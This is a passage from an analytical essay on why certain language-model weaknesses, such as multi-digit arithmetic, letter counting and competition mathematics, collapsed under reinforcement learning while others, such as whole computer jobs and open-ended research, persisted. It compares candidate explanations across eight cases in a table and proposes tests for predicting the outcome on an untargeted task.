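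Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original for up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. It had no clear lead on three other benchmarks, however, and the judge of the reasoning was itself a language model. Yue and colleagues had also read some solutions themselves, and for five of six hard AIME problems they found at least one valid argument by the original model. Guessing probably explains only part of the original models' advantage.

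Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had learned. The network had to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The harder strings needed more single steps than the output limit allowed, so it had to find shortcuts that combined several rules. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved some of them within 16 attempts.

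They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, on simplifying logic circuits. At first it solved hardly any of the over-length problems in 1,024 attempts. It later solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every solution used a valid shortcut. The shortcuts were new, but the model built them from rules it had already learned, and the output limit created an unusually strong incentive to find them.

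Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of this length but not pass@128. It raised pass@128 on longer problems, most consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could do reliably. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new ability because pretraining had already covered their mathematics and programming problems well.

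A model's earlier training also limits which methods it can use. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught copies of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or either method. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the copies taught both methods learned when to use each and got at least 95% right. Those taught only one stalled at about 50 to 60%, and none developed a method it hadn't been taught.

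Agents that use tools might gain more, because they can find information they could never guess. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search for answers to questions that need two searches in sequence. The original model solved 77 of 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained version solved 81. The trained version solved five questions that the original had missed, but missed one that the original had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

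Multiplication is the clearest case against the idea that models always have the ability before developers target it. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply long numbers only when Deng and colleagues trained it on written steps and gradually removed them. The steps taught it a procedure, much as distillation does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 is harder to classify. The base model's low score could have come from solving a few problems every time or many problems occasionally, and only the second would mean that it already had the ability.

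### Tasks that split into short steps

The second explanation is that some tasks divide into easy steps, so a model can do them once it writes the steps down. In this theory, the fixed number of layers in a network limits how many operations it can do in sequence in a single pass. A network with 50 layers does 50 rounds of computation, one after another, though each round can process many tokens in parallel. If a task needs 1,000 operations that each depend on the previous result, and no shortcut exists, a single pass has too few rounds.

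Wei explains that a chain of thought removes this limit. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens, the longest possible sequence of operations grows from about L to about L × T. With 50 layers and 1,000 tokens, it grows from about 50 operations to about 50,000.

The theory doesn't predict the length at which a particular network will fail, because parallel work can replace many sequential steps. The successful network that Bai and colleagues studied computed many digit products in parallel, so two layers were enough for four-digit multiplication.

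The best evidence for this explanation is GPT-5's multiplication, which was poor when the model couldn't reason before answering and nearly perfect when it could. But writing out steps hardly helped GPT-4 with seven-digit products, and it lowered the scores of 2021 models on the MATH benchmark. Written steps help only if the model chooses the right ones and carries them out reliably.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether models that master individual steps can combine them. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem.

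Reinforcement learning didn't help two of the three models because they never produced a correct solution to reward. The third, Gemma-3-1B, improved from 0% to 47.6%. It had occasionally solved a few of the training problems beforehand, according to its training records. A small number of worked examples helped the other two a lot. After 100 examples of mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 6.4% right, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%. After 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised its score from 75.1% to 98.8%.

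*OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills produced strong results on each, but in almost all cases the models still failed at problems that required two skills together, so easy steps are not enough on their own.

### Exact examples without limit

A program can write a million letter-counting questions, each with the correct answer. Generating problems this way is different from being able to check answers easily. An answer to a contest problem is easy to check against a key, but people have to invent the problem.

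*Frontier Learning* (2026) supports the idea that a generator helps. It describes a training method in which a program keeps producing puzzles at the limit of the model's ability. On one puzzle task, the method scored 71.8 against 33.3 for the alternatives, which had stopped improving. But the alternatives included varying the puzzles at random, so some of the advantage probably came from choosing the right difficulty, not just from having more puzzles.

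Multiplication again counts against the explanation, this time because GPT-3 did not learn a method that worked on larger numbers, even from plentiful examples. A program can write many question-and-answer pairs, but none of them include the intermediate steps.

Unlimited examples aren't necessary either. DeepSeek's model made most of its gain on AIME while training on a fixed set of questions, because its many attempts at each one gave it new solutions to learn from.

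### Narrow skills and broad labels

Weaknesses are harder to fix on tasks that need many skills than on tasks that need one, because an error in any skill can cause a failure. If a freelance project requires ten skills and a model applies each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish about 35% of such projects without a mistake (0.9¹⁰).

The best evidence comes from research, where AI systems quickly overcame their weakness at reproducing published results but not their weakness at research as a whole. The *OMEGA* results also fit, because training improved separate skills more easily than the ability to combine them.

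Narrowness alone does not explain which weaknesses collapsed quickly. Competition mathematics covers algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, yet the weakness there collapsed, as did the weakness in olympiad proofs. Reading a clock is a much narrower skill, and that weakness has lasted longer. It is also hard to say what counts as one skill. Training GPT-4o to count r's helped it count m's but not a's, so even counting letters may be more than one skill for a model.

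### Fame and commercial value

Developers may have worked harder on weaknesses that embarrassed them or lost them customers. Google trained a model for the olympiad, and Anthropic added a letter-counting instruction to Claude's system prompt. Companies don't publish how much they spend on each weakness, so the only available proxies for effort are how well known a weakness was and how commercially valuable it was to fix.

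Commercial value and publicity are poor predictors of success. An agent that could reliably do whole jobs would be worth far more than one that could count letters, and companies have invested heavily in agents, but the best model still failed most freelance projects in July 2026. False statements caused years of bad publicity before guessing rates fell sharply. A famous weakness may also receive only a patch, as with the "strawberry" fix of April 2026.

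A weakness can also shrink without developers targeting it. OpenAI's reasoning models became much better at multiplication, though there was no public sign that the company cared about multiplication itself. Training in reasoning was valuable for other purposes.

### Eight cases compared

The table rates each case by the situation when developers began working on it. "Valuable" means valuable to the companies that make the models.

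| Case | Outcome by late 2026 | Cheap to check | Ability already present | Short, easy steps | Unlimited exact examples | Narrow skill | Famous or valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit arithmetic | Collapsed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Counting letters | Collapsed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final-answer mathematics | Collapsed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
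| Olympiad proofs | Collapsed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
| Guessing on factual questions | Uncertain | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Reading clocks | Persisted, tentatively | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Whole jobs at a computer | Persisted | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
| Open-ended research | Persisted | No | Disputed | No | No | No | Yes |

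The reasons for the disputed entries are as follows:

- **Cheap to check.** No program could check a proof in English, but developers later trained models that could grade one cheaply.
- **Ability already present.** Outsiders can't sample the leading companies' models as they were before reinforcement learning, so pass@k evidence comes from smaller open models. For arithmetic, GPT-4 knew how to multiply single digits, but GPT-2 had to learn how to combine the results.
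- **Short, easy steps.** Each line of a solution or proof may be simple, but choosing the next one is difficult. Reading a clock takes only a few steps, but models get the first one wrong when they confuse the hands. Most steps in a job are easy too, but one unnoticed mistake can ruin the result.
- **Unlimited exact examples.** A program can write endless factual questions, but whether a model should answer or decline depends on what that model knows. A program can also draw endless clocks, but not photograph real ones.
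- **Famous or valuable.** Arithmetic is a favourite test among researchers, but calculators already do it. Clock reading has attracted some press coverage, but companies haven't competed over it as they have over the olympiad.

If we exclude guessing on factual questions, whose outcome is uncertain, no column separates the four weaknesses that collapsed from the three that survived unless some disputed entries are settled in its favor. Easy checking comes closest, with clocks as the only clear exception. Unlimited examples and narrowness fail as explanations because the weaknesses in both kinds of competition mathematics collapsed without them. Fame and value fail because companies badly want agents that can do whole jobs and research, yet those weaknesses persist. Present ability and short steps fit only if four or more disputed entries in each column are settled in their favor.

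A better rule is that a weakness collapses quickly only if it is easy to check and also either famous or valuable. This fits all seven cases, provided that arithmetic counts as valuable, clocks don't, and proofs count as checkable. It is close to Karpathy's view that progress depends on how easily results can be checked and how much attention a task gets in training. Comparing proofs with whole jobs also supports the role of checking, since those two rows of the table differ only in that column. But jobs differ from proofs in many ways that the table leaves out, such as their length and the number of programs involved.

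Seven cases are far too few to establish such a rule. With three disputed entries, a rule fits whenever the other four cases come out right, which would happen one time in 16 if coin flips decided them. The six columns and the 15 possible pairs of columns give 21 rules to try. If each had one chance in 16 and they were independent, at least one would fit by luck 74% of the time:

1 − (15/16)²¹ ≈ 0.74

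The real rules overlap, so the figure is only rough, but it shows how little a perfect fit means here.

Isolating one cause also requires cases that differ in that factor but match in the others. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight. Arithmetic and letter counting have nearly the same ratings, as do whole jobs and research, so the cases cover even fewer distinct kinds of situation. Knowing the outcomes may also have influenced the ratings.

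### Predictions for a weakness not yet targeted

These explanations would be more useful if they could predict the outcome before a developer starts working on a weakness. Suppose a developer decides to train models on the SyntaxBench task of returning the exact text between two character positions. The best open model got only 27 of 400 questions right on this task.

**Drawing out.** If the ability is already present, a model should sometimes succeed when it makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning should then improve it quickly. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, give a way to estimate the chance of this in advance. They trained tiny models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A group of N attempts at a puzzle can teach the model to switch tools only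 if at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups is

E = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

where pᵢ is the model's chance of succeeding in that way on problem i before training. About half of the runs learned to switch when E was 35, one in ten when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

If the best open model in SyntaxBench has a 6.75% chance of success on every passage, 67% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and the model will reach the threshold of 35 such groups after about 52. A model with a 0.5% chance will need about 450. The threshold comes from models with at most 85 million weights and changes with the training method, so only the difference between 52 and 450 is informative. The best model may instead solve the same 27 questions every time and never the others, so its developer should measure pass@k first.

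If a model never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning alone should fail, but a few worked solutions should help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points when they first trained models on a small number of solutions from a stronger model, using problems near the limit of the weaker models' ability, and repeated this over three rounds.

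**Short steps.** A model that numbers the characters one by one should succeed, and the failure should return when the reasoning budget is too small or the passage too long. Qu proposes a test that shows where the difficulty lies. Researchers give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measure

G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

where H(t) is the chance that the model completes the rest correctly. If handing over the first few hundred numbered characters greatly improves the result, the model can carry on the procedure but has trouble starting it or keeping it going for long enough.

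If these weaknesses collapsed quickly because developers could generate unlimited examples, training on a steady supply of new passages should work much better than training repeatedly on a fixed set of, say, 1,000. If both work equally well, the ability to generate new passages isn't what matters.

If narrowness explains why a weakness collapsed quickly, the weakness should disappear without much improvement in related tasks, such as aligning tables or finding rhymes. Broad weaknesses should disappear in parts, some years before others.

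**Fame and value.** A failure that few customers will ever complain about should last, however easy it would be to fix. Unlike the other explanations, which mostly concern what happens once training begins, this one concerns whether developers will train for the task at all. If leading models become good at a task that nobody has publicised or trained for, fame can't be the reason, and improvement in general reasoning becomes a more likely explanation.
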